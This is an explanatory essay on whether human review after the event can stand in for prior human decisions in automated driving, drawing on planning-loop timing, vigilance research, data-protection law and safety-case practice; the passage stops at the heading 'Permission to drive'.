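# Human review of automated outcomes where prior human decisions are impractical, as in autonomous driving

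## Why no person can decide before the vehicle acts

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all of the driving within set conditions, with no person supervising each manoeuvre. Those conditions, called the operational design domain, include the roads, speeds and weather for which engineers built the system. The best-known example of an ADS in use is a robotaxi that carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. When such a car brakes for a child or pulls out around a delivery van, no person has considered the manoeuvre beforehand.

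Other automated systems often leave time for a person to decide before they act. A loan officer, for example, can read a computer's recommendation and overrule it before the bank sends a refusal. This is a prior human decision, meaning a person's judgement on a particular case before the system acts on it (lawyers often call it an *ex ante* decision). Human oversight is a much wider term for all human supervision of a system before, during and after it acts, from an engineer's choice of the streets on which a car may drive to an investigator's work after a crash. Outcome review is the part of oversight in which a person assesses, after the system has acted, what it did and what followed.

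It is impractical for a person to decide before the vehicle acts because there is too little time, there are too many decisions, and a person who only watches stops paying attention. These problems have different remedies, and the loss of attention persists even where there is enough time and there are few decisions.

### What the system does in each cycle

An ADS senses, predicts, plans and acts in a repeating loop. Software uses data from cameras, radar and usually lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to work out where the car is and what surrounds it. The ADS then predicts how other road users may move over the next few seconds, compares possible paths and speeds for the car, and selects one. It carries out this plan by sending commands to the steering, brakes and motor. By the time the car has driven a metre or two of the selected path, the loop has run again on fresh data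 and replaced the plan with a new one.

Suppose an autonomous car is overtaking a cyclist beside a row of parked cars when a door opens ahead of her. The prediction step now gives some probability that she will swing out, so the next plan moves the car half a metre away from her and slows it slightly. If the door closes again, later plans undo most of that change. The overtaking consists of several dozen small corrections like these, and the system never makes a single decision to overtake that it could submit for approval.

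*Beyond Planning* (2026) describes a research system whose processing loop runs 20 times a second, which leaves 50 milliseconds for each cycle, and perception alone takes about 16 of them. *AlphaTruck* (2026), which describes an off-road truck, points out that each command is based on a state of the world that is already out of date by the time the computation took. While the truck is driving, its engineers switch off the visualisation tools that show people what the software perceives, because the tools use enough computing power to slow the loop.

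Driver assistance differs from autonomous driving, although the cars can look alike. The engineering body SAE International sorts automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. The review *Underload on the Road* (2021) distinguishes them by who drives, who watches the road and who takes over when something goes wrong. At Level 2, the system steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout and take over when needed. At Level 3, the system watches the road and the human takes over when it reaches its limits. From Level 4 upwards, the system doesn't rely on a human to take over. Even at Level 2, the driver doesn't decide on each manoeuvre beforehand, but can correct the car after it acts.

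### Too little time, too many decisions

At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres every second. Assuming a person takes 1.5 seconds to notice a hazard, understand it and press the brake, the car travels about 21 metres before braking starts. Real reaction times vary a good deal with the person and how unexpected the hazard is. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, the car reaches that spot after 1.44 seconds, still at full speed. At 100 km/h the distance travelled before braking doubles to about 42 metres.

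This calculation understates the time a person would need to approve a manoeuvre, since it assumes someone who is already looking at the road with a foot near the pedal. The person would also have to read the proposed plan, compare it with the scene and answer, all while the scene kept changing. The table shows how far the planning loop would get ahead of the person at three planning rates.

| Plans per second | Time per plan | Distance per plan at 50 km/h | Plans made in 1.5 seconds | Plans per hour |
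|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 ms | 2.8 m | 7.5 | 18,000 |
| 10 | 100 ms | 1.4 m | 15 | 36,000 |
| 20 | 50 ms | 0.7 m | 30 | 72,000 |

*Beyond Planning* reports a test that suggests the car can't simply carry on with its last command while it waits for a person to answer. The researchers slowed the system's perception and compared two ways of bridging the gap between updates. The driving score hardly changed when a fast control path kept correcting the car between updates, but performance collapsed at five updates a second when the car held each command until the next update. A wait of a fifth of a second was therefore already too long, and a human answer would take several times that.

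*REINS* (2026) addresses a similar difficulty with slow machine reasoning. Its highway planner runs five times a second, and when it meets a situation for which it has no rule, a slower process works one out in about 1.6 seconds, close to the human reaction time assumed above. In the paper's scheme for real deployment, the car immediately takes a cautious fallback action, which needs only a few milliseconds to compute. The new rule comes too late for the situation that prompted it, but the car can use it in later encounters. Remote assistance, in which a distant person gives the vehicle advice or permission, is another option when the vehicle can safely stand still, but a car in moving traffic rarely can.

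Even if there were time to review each decision, there would be too many for a person to handle. A system that replans ten times a second makes 36,000 choices an hour. A reviewer who spent five seconds on each would need 50 hours to approve one hour of driving by one car. Reviewing only the choices that matter would cut the workload enormously, since nearly all of them are trivial, but someone would have to know in advance which ones matter. A collision may result from the last braking command, or from a choice of speed four seconds earlier, when nothing on the road looked wrong.

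Identifying when a decision is made is hard in much slower settings too. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* reports on an English local authority that used software to pick out older people at risk of falling. The staff involved had months to discuss which step was the decision, but they disagreed. Most of the project team held that the real decision was made when a member of staff telephoned the person and chose a service. A colleague who dealt with data privacy argued that passing the software's list to the call centre was already a decision.

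Prior human review can be impractical because there is too little time or because there are too many decisions. An airbag may fire only once in the life of a car, but it has to do so within hundredths of a second, so hiring more reviewers would not help. A large bank may receive a million loan applications, but it has days to consider each and could hire more reviewers to handle them. Driving presents both problems, since the vehicle must make many decisions with little time for each.

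### A supervisor whose attention fades

People are poor at watching for things that hardly ever happen, which is a problem for Level 2 systems and for test vehicles with safety drivers, since both rely on a person in the car to watch and step in when necessary. Psychologists have studied this problem since Norman Mackworth's experiments on radar operators in the 1940s. They call it the vigilance decrement, meaning that people detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch. According to the review *Underload on the Road*, most of the decline comes within the first 15 minutes. Long, undemanding tasks with rare targets bring it on, and supervising a car on a motorway is one of them. The review cites an analysis of a more highly automated vehicle whose driver had to act only once every 150 to 250 miles.

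*Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (Rice University, 2019) describes an experiment in which 60 licensed drivers sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched for vehicles that had stopped dangerously at junctions. Their accuracy fell by between 7 and 21 percent over the drive. Even in the first ten minutes, their success rate was at best about 88 percent.

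The most informative study of what happens when the automation fails is *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), from the Technical University of Munich. In the study, 45 people each made five simulated 25-minute city commutes over 9 to 13 days, in a car with Level 2 assistance that could handle traffic lights and pedestrians. A camera system tracked the driver's gaze and gave a warning after five seconds of looking away, or after ten seconds in total within any half minute. The assistance worked flawlessly for 22 of the drivers. For the other 23, it reached its limits five times on every drive, and each time the car gave them four seconds' notice to take over.

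About 19 minutes into the last drive, the assistance failed without warning. A construction barricade blocked the lane, with a 10 km/h sign 50 metres before it. The car reacted to neither, and its display still showed the system as active. At 30 km/h, a driver had 5.8 seconds between the sign and the barricade, almost four times the reaction time assumed above. Of the 22 drivers who had experienced only flawless assistance, 19 intervened after passing the sign. Eight of those 19 came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two of them crashed. Of the 23 drivers who had experienced the system's limits, 15 intervened after passing the sign, four came within 1.5 seconds of a collision and one crashed. The second group also reacted significantly faster.

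A difference of one crash between the groups is too small to be meaningful by itself, and the researchers ran the groups as separate studies some months apart, without assigning drivers to them at random. Most of the participants were young men. No group drove manually, so the results can't show how many people would have hit the barricade while steering themselves. Drivers looked away from the road about 20 percent of the time in all five drives, probably because the gaze warnings kept the total from rising, but single glances away seemed to grow longer. Still, an attentive driver had ample time to stop, so lack of time does not explain why three people hit the barricade in a car with a monitoring system modelled on current regulation.

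Some researchers doubt that the vigilance decrement exists outside the laboratory. The psychologist Peter Hancock attributes it to the artificial vigil that experimenters impose. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* counters that similar failures appear in realistic driving, surveillance and military monitoring. But *Mind the road* found no overall effect of time on how quickly people responded to hazards in a simulator. Responses did slow slightly over time under automation, though not in manual driving.

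Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, followed 29 people who drove a Volvo with lane centring and adaptive cruise control on real roads for four weeks. In the last two weeks, they were more likely to be distracted or have both hands off the wheel with the assistance on than when driving manually. One of the three groups was highly distracted from the start. The size of the effect evidently depends on the driver, the road and the monitoring system, but it would be unwise for a safety argument to rely on a person to stay alert for hours in case of one failure. Staying alert also gets harder as the technology improves, because a more reliable car gives its supervisor less to do.

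### The right to a human decision

Legal limits on automated decisions long predate self-driving cars. The French data protection law of 1978, whose final text appears in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), barred courts from basing any judgement of a person's conduct on an automated profile, and barred public authorities and private bodies from relying on such a profile alone. The European Union included a related right in its data protection directive of 1995. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, found that neither measure had much practical effect. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contract, consent and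 authorisation by law. *The right to human decision* distinguishes three forms of such a right: people may contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, they may opt out in favour of a human decision-maker, or the law may exclude machines from certain kinds of decision. European law has used all three. The French rule for courts was an exclusion, Huq reads the first paragraph of Article 22 as an opt-out, and the third paragraph, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, lets people obtain human intervention and contest the decision where the law permits an automated one. Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights*, traces similar provisions in China's data protection law of 2021 and in an African Union convention.

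Legislators wrote these rules with files and applications in mind, and the three forms work very differently on the road, whether or not Article 22 applies to braking at all. Excluding machines would mean banning driverless cars. A passenger can opt out by calling a taxi with a human driver, but a pedestrian cannot choose what kind of car comes round the corner. Everyone can contest a decision, but only after the car has acted, and a collision cannot be undone in the way that a bank can reverse a wrongly refused loan. Huq argues that claims to a human decision concern when people are involved, not whether they are, since people design and train the machines in any case. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, goes further and concludes that the right has failed in all its aims, from accuracy to dignity, and that the law needs other ways to foster human agency. For driving,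 the practical dispute is about timing, which the Global Privacy Assembly, an international forum of data protection authorities, has addressed in a resolution on human oversight.

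## When a later human review can stand in for a prior human decision

The idea that a later human assessment can replace a missing prior decision predates the Assembly's resolution. The Public Voice, a civil-society coalition, announced its *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* at the 2018 international conference of data protection commissioners. One of the principles is a right to a human determination. In the explanatory memorandum, the coalition acknowledged that it would often be impractical to require a human decision before an automated one, giving autonomous vehicles as an example. It still wanted accountability, so it interpreted the principle as requiring "a human assessment of the outcome" whenever an automated system fails.

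The Public Voice's claim is narrow because it asked for a human assessment of the outcome only after a failure and gave accountability as the only reason. In the same memorandum, it told institutions to assess a system before deployment, to drop a project that carries substantial risks, and to terminate any system that is no longer under human control. Whether outcome review can do more than provide accountability depends on what else a prior human decision would have done.

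### What a prior human decision does

According to Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) in *Humans in the Loop*, lawmakers who require a person in an automated process rarely explain what that person is for. Without a stated purpose, nobody can tell whether adding the person has worked. The paper lists nine possible purposes: to correct errors, to provide a backstop when the system breaks down, to give reasons, to respect the dignity of the people affected, to take responsibility, to show that somebody has done something, to slow the system down, to preserve jobs, and to connect the system with its users. Some of these, such as preserving jobs, have little to do with whether a car should have braked. Five functions of a person's judgement on a particular case matter here: preventing harm, considering the individual, giving the act authority, making someone answerable and producing learning.

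Outcome review cannot prevent harm to the person who is already hurt. It can only protect people who encounter the system later. That is a serious loss, but its size depends on how good the prior human decision would have been. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and began taking their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93 percent of its accusations to be wrong. Where a person had reviewed the case, 44 percent were still wrong, even though no reviewer had to decide within a second. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure exactly what the reviewers contributed.

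Considering the individual means noticing what a general rule leaves out. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that assumes doctors can give a blood transfusion when it estimates the risk of a treatment. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness would adjust the estimate. Automating driving loses less of this individual consideration, because human drivers can seldom offer it. A driver who sees a man step off the kerb seldom knows that he is deaf or has just had a hip operation, and has no time to find out, but the man can explain this to a reviewer afterwards.

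People also want a person to consider their case because they dislike a machine treating them as a collection of data points. Shany (2025), in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, describes two resulting demands, to opt out of automated decisions or to challenge them before a human. Outcome review can satisfy the demand for a challenge if the reviewer hears the person. An engineer who reviews the car's performance from sensor logs, without speaking to the injured cyclist, has not considered her case.

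Authority is harder to supply afterwards. A warrant makes a search lawful if a judge signs it beforehand, but not if the judge signs it the next day. The law allows some exceptions, such as letting a company adopt a contract that its agent signed without permission, but nobody can approve a collision afterwards on behalf of the person the car hit. However, driving does not usually need this kind of authority for each manoeuvre, because traffic law and a permit or approval provide it before the car sets off.

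The case for human authority is stronger for the later review than for the driving decision. A review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, discusses an article by Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson on "role-reversible" judgement, the idea that in a democracy, anyone who dispenses justice should also be liable to face the laws they apply. Braking for a pedestrian is not dispensing justice, but deciding afterwards whether the car treated the pedestrian acceptably comes much closer. A reviewer who also crosses streets could be the pedestrian in such a case as well as the person judging it.

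Outcome review can make someone answerable, as The Public Voice intended, but only if somebody has assigned responsibility beforehand. Otherwise people tend to blame whoever was closest to the failure. Crootof and colleagues recount the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which killed ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system let helmsmen transfer steering control without realising it, and showed which station had control in type so small that two of them missed it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then pledged nearly half a billion dollars to fit a modified version of the system to its destroyers over the following decade. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise warns against scapegoating people for failures that were often outside their control. A remote assistant or junior reviewer for driverless cars could be blamed in the same way.

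People can learn more from reviewing outcomes than from making prior decisions. A supervisor who vetoes a manoeuvre never finds out whether it would have ended badly. A reviewer sees what the car did, how other road users responded and what happened in the end, and can compare the case with thousands of others. But knowing the outcome can distort the reviewer's judgement of what was foreseeable, which is a reason to design the review carefully.

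### The Global Privacy Assembly's resolution

The most considered official statement on the timing of human review is the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025). The Canadian privacy commissioner's office submitted it with 13 co-sponsors, including the European Data Protection Supervisor and the French, Irish and Korean authorities. The United States Federal Trade Commission abstained. The resolution isn't binding, but its supporters include many of the regulators who enforce rules on automated decisions.

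The Assembly uses "human oversight" for supervision throughout a decision-making process, and "human review" for the part of it that takes place after a decision and lets the affected person give their point of view. By that definition, an internal crash analysis that leaves out the injured person is not human review, however thorough it is.

The Assembly accepts that meaningful human oversight may be impossible where a process makes so many decisions so quickly that monitoring each one is impracticable. Automated driving fits this description. In such cases, the Assembly tells organisations to consider other means, such as analysing samples. But it also states that oversight is "unlikely to be meaningful or effective" if recourse is available only after the individual has felt the impact of the decision, as happens when a car hits someone.

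The two passages are compatible, but together they offer an operator less support than the passage on scale does alone. The Assembly presents sampling as an alternative where meaningful oversight may not be possible, and does not call it a form of meaningful oversight. An operator that reviews its cars' conduct only afterwards can therefore cite the resolution in support of the practice, but would struggle to claim that people meaningfully oversee each manoeuvre. This distinction has legal consequences because the Assembly considers a decision fully automated when it lacks sufficient and meaningful human oversight, and some data protection laws restrict fully automated decisions.

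Sampling also works badly for rare faults, though it works well for common ones, such as a tendency to stop too far from the kerb. Suppose a car makes ten choices a second and one in ten million is dangerously wrong, or about one every 278 hours of driving. If *p* is the share of dangerous choices and reviewers draw *n* choices at random, their chance of finding at least one dangerous choice is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95 percent chance, they need *n* to be about 3/*p*, or 30 million choices, which would take more than 40,000 hours to review at five seconds each. Random samples can show whether the system usually performs as expected, but reviewers also need a method that picks out the dangerous moments.

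The Assembly also suggests that designers set a risk level above which the system automatically refers a decision to a person before acting. A bank can do this with an unusual loan, but an automated vehicle can do it only when it can wait safely, such as when it is stopped behind a stalled lorry and asks for remote assistance. With a danger such as a child running into the road, the higher the risk, the less time the car has to wait for a person to decide.

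The rest of the resolution concerns the person who oversees, and most of it applies equally to someone who works after the event:

- Overseers should be able to act independently, without fear of repercussions, and should know whether their task is to assess a decision, to change it or to make one of their own.
- They need expertise, training, relevant information and a reasonable workload, and may need to speak to the affected person.
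- The organisation should judge them by how diligently they worked, whatever the outcome, and remains accountable for the decision itself.
- It should record their reasons and look for patterns in the decisions they reject. It should also test them, for instance by slipping incorrect decisions into their work to see whether they notice.

The Assembly adds that human oversight is not an adequate remedy for a system that is badly designed or used in the wrong place. An operator therefore cannot justify putting a poor driving system on the road by promising to review its crashes.

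### What scholars would put in place of the missing decision

Huq gives the strongest legal argument for letting later human review replace a prior human decision. He reasons that because people design and train every machine, a right to a human decision must apply after the machine has dealt with a particular person. He compares this right to what lawyers call a standard, such as a duty to drive reasonably. A judge decides much of what a standard requires after someone has acted, whereas the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, is set beforehand. He therefore suggests that Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation is best read as requiring human review after the event rather than a human decision before it.

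Huq, however, doesn't think the right is worth having. He examines four possible justifications: accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and wider effects on society. None, he finds, supports a general right to a human decision. He tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead, which at least requires that a tool not rely on flawed training data and that it meet common industry standards of performance. Cary Coglianese endorses this in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), and quotes Huq's conclusion that a flawed tool creates a duty to provide a better machine decision, not human review afterwards.

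For a pedestrian, Huq's argument is persuasive up to a point. She would rather the car stopped than have a panel later criticize it for not stopping. But somebody has to find out whether the car is well calibrated, and much of the evidence comes from what it has done on the road. Huq recommends frequent auditing and doubts that individuals pressing their own claims are a reliable safeguard. His argument therefore counts against treating a later human hearing as sufficient, but it supports systematic review of outcomes to improve the machine. He wrote about state decisions, such as bail and welfare, so the argument needs some adapting for a private robotaxi.

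Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, goes further and argues that the law should sometimes require automation and forbid human intervention. She objects to reflexively requiring a human wherever the stakes are high, and wants lawmakers to compare machines with actual human performance. One of her examples is a 2023 California bill that would have required a human safety operator in self-driving trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and vetoed a nearly identical bill in 2024. Another example is airspace where aircraft may fly as little as 1,000 feet apart vertically, provided they use autopilot.

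Lobel's evidence is weaker than her principle. She cites the United States road safety agency for the claim that 94 percent of serious crashes are due to human error, but the agency's figure refers to the last failure in the chain of events before a crash, and the agency warned in its own report against reading that failure as the cause. Her aviation example is also limited, because trained pilots remain on board. The principle is still sound, but it applies to people who intervene while the machine is working, so it gives no reason to dispense with outcome review. Lobel would compare humans with machines partly on how easily failures can be traced and how well each learns, and both require somebody to examine what happened.

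Huq and Lobel assume that people can recognise a better decision when they see one. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, disputes this. Even someone who knew all the facts and could program a car perfectly might not know what it ought to do, which philosophers call normative uncertainty. A car whose only aim was safety would never drive anywhere, so somebody must decide how much risk is worth taking to make progress, and reasonable people may be unsure of the answer.

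Cox concludes that the useful question is how much to decide at once, or the "scope of choice". A diner can order dish by dish or agree to a set menu. A court has reason to decide narrowly, because part of its job is to confront hard cases one at a time. A self-driving car probably needs a broad rule chosen in advance, because there is no time for debate on the road and the main aim is to avoid dilemmas. Human drivers rely on rules of thumb for the same reasons. New cases can also reveal that people were less sure of a rule than they had thought. Reviewers can therefore ask whether people still want the rule after seeing what it did, as well as whether the car followed it, a task that neither Huq nor Lobel assigns to outcome review.

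A loan applicant often has both a human decision and an appeal. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) reports that, in Australia, Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller argued that people need a right to human review even when a person made the final decision with the help of AI. A cyclist injured by a self-driving car has only the outcome review, which must serve as both the first human judgement and the appeal. If the reviewer gets it wrong, nobody has looked at her case properly. A review that replaces a prior decision should therefore be open to challenge before someone else.

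### Control without a decision on each manoeuvre

A philosophical theory from the debate about autonomous weapons explains how people might control a system without approving its individual acts. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such control. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who understands what the system can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for it.

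Suppose a robotaxi slows down beside a school because children may run out. It meets the tracking condition if it also slows down for children outside a playground that is missing from its map, since the reason is the same. It fails this condition if it reacts only to the school sign. It meets the tracing condition if, for example, the engineer who approved driving near schools understood how well the system detects small children and accepted responsibility for the approval. Neither condition requires a person to decide just before the car brakes. A person may also lack meaningful control even with both hands on the wheel. The drivers who hit the barricade in the Munich experiment were legally in charge of the car, but they had never experienced its limits or had failed to notice them in time.

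Outcome review can test both conditions. A reviewer can find that the car failed to respond to a relevant fact, or that nobody understood the component that failed. But if no one meets the tracing condition, the review cannot make someone responsible after the event. It can only reveal what philosophers call a responsibility gap. The theory also leaves open whose reasons the car should follow. A passenger in a hurry and a resident with small children may each have good reasons for wanting the car to travel at different speeds.

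European law contains related ideas, but its drafters mostly had other systems in mind. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions with significant effects, but each driving choice is usually trivial, and a significant effect results from a series of them, often only when the car hits something. The article's exceptions also fit poorly, because contract or consent may cover a passenger but not a pedestrian, which leaves authorisation by law. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that the law also gives no guidance on how to judge the quality of a later human review.

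Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures include the power to intervene or stop the system. The Act largely leaves road vehicles to separate rules on vehicle approval, so the article matters to robotaxis mainly as a model for those rules. It fits them badly because it is designed for an overseer who can interrupt a harmful act. However, it allows the measures to vary with a system's autonomy and context. A control room that can withdraw a fleet from a flooded district might therefore qualify, but a team that only reads crash reports would not.

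### Harm that can be undone

Later human review is a fair substitute for a prior human decision when it can remedy a wrong outcome. The policies that *The right to human decision* examines give human reviewers final authority over an automated decision, which presumes that there is still something to decide. How much is left to decide varies greatly between systems.

| Automated act | What a later reviewer can restore | What the reviewer cannot restore |
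|---|---|---|
| A bank blocks a card payment | The payment and the use of the card | The flight that the customer missed |
| A platform removes a post | The post | Its readers on the day that it mattered |
| A faulty program makes a trade at an absurd price | The positions of buyer and seller, if the exchange cancels the trade | Losses on other trades that people made in reliance on it |
| A relay disconnects a healthy power line | The supply, often within minutes | Whatever depended on the power meanwhile |
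| A vehicle injures a pedestrian | Money for care and lost income | The pedestrian's health |

The first three cases are mostly, but not fully, reversible. US exchanges cancelled thousands of trades after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Michigan reversed about 44,000 fraud cases and refunded 21 million dollars, but a refund years later doesn't give people back the time when they could not pay their rent. Reversal loses value with delay, so even a review that can in principle undo the harm must come quickly.

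In these fields, people could insist on a prior human decision if they accepted slower results. Crootof and colleagues mention that regulators could require human approval of individual trades to slow down high-frequency trading. The market would still function more or less as it did before computers, whereas an autonomous car that had to wait for human approval of each decision could not drive.

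Protective relays on the power grid resemble autonomous driving more closely. A relay measures the current and voltage on a line and signals a circuit breaker to open when it detects a fault. It must act within a fraction of a second, because a short circuit can destroy equipment or start a fire long before an operator could respond. Engineers choose the settings in advance, but nobody approves each operation beforehand. Under North American reliability standards, the owners of the main transmission equipment review relay operations afterwards to determine whether the protection worked correctly, and plan corrections where it didn't. They look for failures to disconnect a faulty line as well as unnecessary disconnections.

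Protective relays show that a society can accept after-the-event review of machines that act too fast for people, even when their mistakes cause serious harm. Relay operations helped to spread the blackout of August 2003, which cut off power to some 50 million people in the United States and Canada. But the comparison supports outcome review only when it is combined with careful work beforehand. A relay responds to a few electrical quantities, and engineers can calculate and test its response to most faults before they connect it. An autonomous vehicle encounters cyclists, dogs, roadworks and police officers who wave it through a red light. Engineers can test a much smaller share of these situations in advance, so safety depends more on later review, even though the worst outcomes are irreversible.

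Irreversibility does not rule out substituting later review for a prior decision in driving, as it would if the review replaced a careful human decision before each dangerous manoeuvre. Human drivers do not make such decisions either. A driver who swerves to avoid a child acts largely by reflex. Society licenses the driver beforehand, sets general rules and lets a court examine the swerve afterwards. In an emergency, an automated vehicle therefore often replaces a reflex, which serves few of the five functions of a considered decision. However, a human driver also shares the physical danger, can tell the court what he or she saw, and may have chosen to slow down well before the emergency. A company that takes the driver out of the car has to replace those safeguards too.

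Before the car drives, somebody has to decide whether the risk of death or serious injury is acceptable. They should not factor in the possibility of a later review, and should assume that no review will help the victims. Reviewers can then use the outcomes to check whether the assessment was right.

### Whether one review decides the next case

Supporters of outcome review also argue that reviewing one event can serve as a prior human decision about later ones. Every car in a fleet normally runs the same software, so a person who reviews today's near miss and decides to leave the software alone has also decided how the cars will act in a similar situation tomorrow. This is not true of human drivers, because a lesson that one driver learns from a crash does not reach all the others.

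Much of this is true. The review comes before the next event, and the reviewer may have hours or weeks to think about a choice that the car makes in milliseconds. This also fits Cox's account, because the reviewer uses a concrete case to set a broad rule. But a rule for a class of situations differs from a judgement on a particular one. The next cyclist may be faster, or the road wetter, and a small difference in what the sensors detect can change what the software does. The reviewer has to decide which future events count as similar, and may be wrong. If the company updates the software in the meantime, the reviewer's conclusion may no longer hold.

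The argument also depends on how quickly the review finishes. The expected number of recurrences during a review is the number of cars multiplied by the hours each drives per day, the rate at which the dangerous situation arises per hour of driving, and the length of the review in days. If the situation arises once in 100,000 hours of driving, each car drives ten hours a day and the review takes 30 days, a fleet of 50 cars can expect 0.15 recurrences. If recurrences are independent, there is an 86 percent chance that the review will finish before one occurs. A fleet of 3,000 cars can expect nine recurrences, and will almost certainly meet the situation again before the review ends.

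A large fleet makes each review more valuable, because the result protects more people, but it also makes a slow review less like a prior decision, because more similar cases occur before the review ends. The remedy is a provisional decision within hours, such as keeping the cars off a certain type of junction until the reviewers finish. Someone must have the power to impose that decision, because a reviewer who can only recommend a change to a product team does not decide how the cars will handle later cases. Even a binding order protects people only if the correction works.

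The argument also does not apply to the first victim, because there was no earlier event to review. In her case, the relevant human decision is the one to put the software on the road.

### Conditions for substitution

Outcome review can reasonably stand in for a prior human decision on each manoeuvre if the following conditions hold:

- There is too little time for a person to decide on the case, and the system cannot safely wait. A large number of cases or the cost of staff is not enough.
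- Identified people decided beforehand where and how the system may act, understood its limits, and accepted the remaining risk of irreversible harm without counting on later review to reduce it.
- Review takes place after every serious event, whether or not anyone complains, and samples of ordinary operation supplement it.
- The affected person can give an account of what happened, receive reasons and challenge the finding before someone who did not make it.
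- The reviewers have the evidence, expertise, time and independence to reach their own conclusion.
- Someone can restrict or stop the whole fleet before the same failure is likely to recur.
- An organisation, named in advance, answers for the outcome and for the quality of the review.

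## What people must decide and record before the vehicle drives

Before a robotaxi leaves the depot, people choose the streets it may use, set its driving rules, decide how much risk is acceptable, argue that the system meets that level, and give it permission to drive. They also choose what it will record. Nobody approves its individual manoeuvres, so a reviewer has to use that record to judge the car's driving against these earlier decisions. A company that leaves either the decisions or the record vague weakens any later review.

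### Decisions that cover many cases at once

When engineers define an operational design domain, they decide thousands of future cases at once. For example, if they keep the cars off roads with trams, no car in the fleet will have to estimate how quickly a tram can stop. Germany requires a separate official decision on where the vehicles may drive. A Level 4 vehicle may drive only in a defined area of public road that the state authority has approved, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages).

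Bitkom, the German digital industry association, objects in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that adding a few adjacent streets can amount to a full new approval. It wants a simpler procedure when the pattern of use and the safety concept stay the same. That seems reasonable, but somebody still has to check that the new streets have no school or blind junction that the safety concept doesn't cover. The operator should also keep dated versions of the map of the approved area, so that a reviewer can tell whether a street was included on the day of a crash.

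Some driving rules can be written as a formula. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, sets a minimum following distance by multiplying the car's speed by a time gap. At 50 km/h, the gap is 1.5 seconds, or 20.8 metres, according to the text on Lexploria, a legal database. A reviewer who has the recorded speed and distance can quickly check whether the car followed this rule.

Other rules replace choices that human drivers never put into words. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2017), in *Autonomous Driving*, gives the example of a traffic light turning yellow. A human driver's habits and mood affect whether she stops, whereas an algorithm produces a definite result from the relevant factors. Suppose engineers allow the car to brake at up to 3 metres per second squared for a yellow light. From 50 km/h it needs about 32 metres to stop, ignoring processing time, so it should stop if the stop line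 is further away than that and drive on if it is closer. If the system has learned from examples, its code may not contain such a rule. Its developers should write down the behaviour they expect, because otherwise a reviewer has nothing to compare the car's conduct with.

People must also decide what the terms in the rules cover. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) reports that in May 2026 UN experts considered a proposal to count animals as "other road users" in the new global rules on automated driving. Some of them asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question to a later meeting.

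The most contested of these decisions is how much risk to accept. The UN rules require a vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises guidance that treats this driver as a general concept, leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it, and does not presume that any one approach is better than the others. This gives manufacturers flexibility, but two companies could apply the same words very differently. The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales ran a consultation that offered three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. The last is the easiest to meet because the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Some respondents thought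 all three were too low.

A single figure for total harm also doesn't show who is harmed. Suppose human drivers in a city seriously injure 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians and cyclists a year, and automation reduces the first number to 40 but raises the second to 30. Total injuries fall by 30 percent, but injuries to people outside cars rise by half. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, warns of this kind of shift. The people who set the acceptable risk should therefore set it for each group of road users before they see the results.

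The safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, brings these decisions together. Its main claim might be that the cars are safe enough in one district at night. Narrower claims support it, for instance that the car detects a pedestrian in dark clothing at 60 metres on an unlit street, and each of those rests on tests, simulations or driving data. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the new UN rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and later monitoring than on pass/fail tests. A safety case can cover many more situations than a fixed test, which engineers can tune a car to pass. However, the manufacturer writes the safety case, and an official may accept a weak one. Precise claims make this less likely, and they let a later reviewer check the car's performance against them. If the car first detected such a pedestrian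 at 25 metres, the reviewer can tell that the 60-metre claim was wrong even if nobody was hurt.

### Permission to drive

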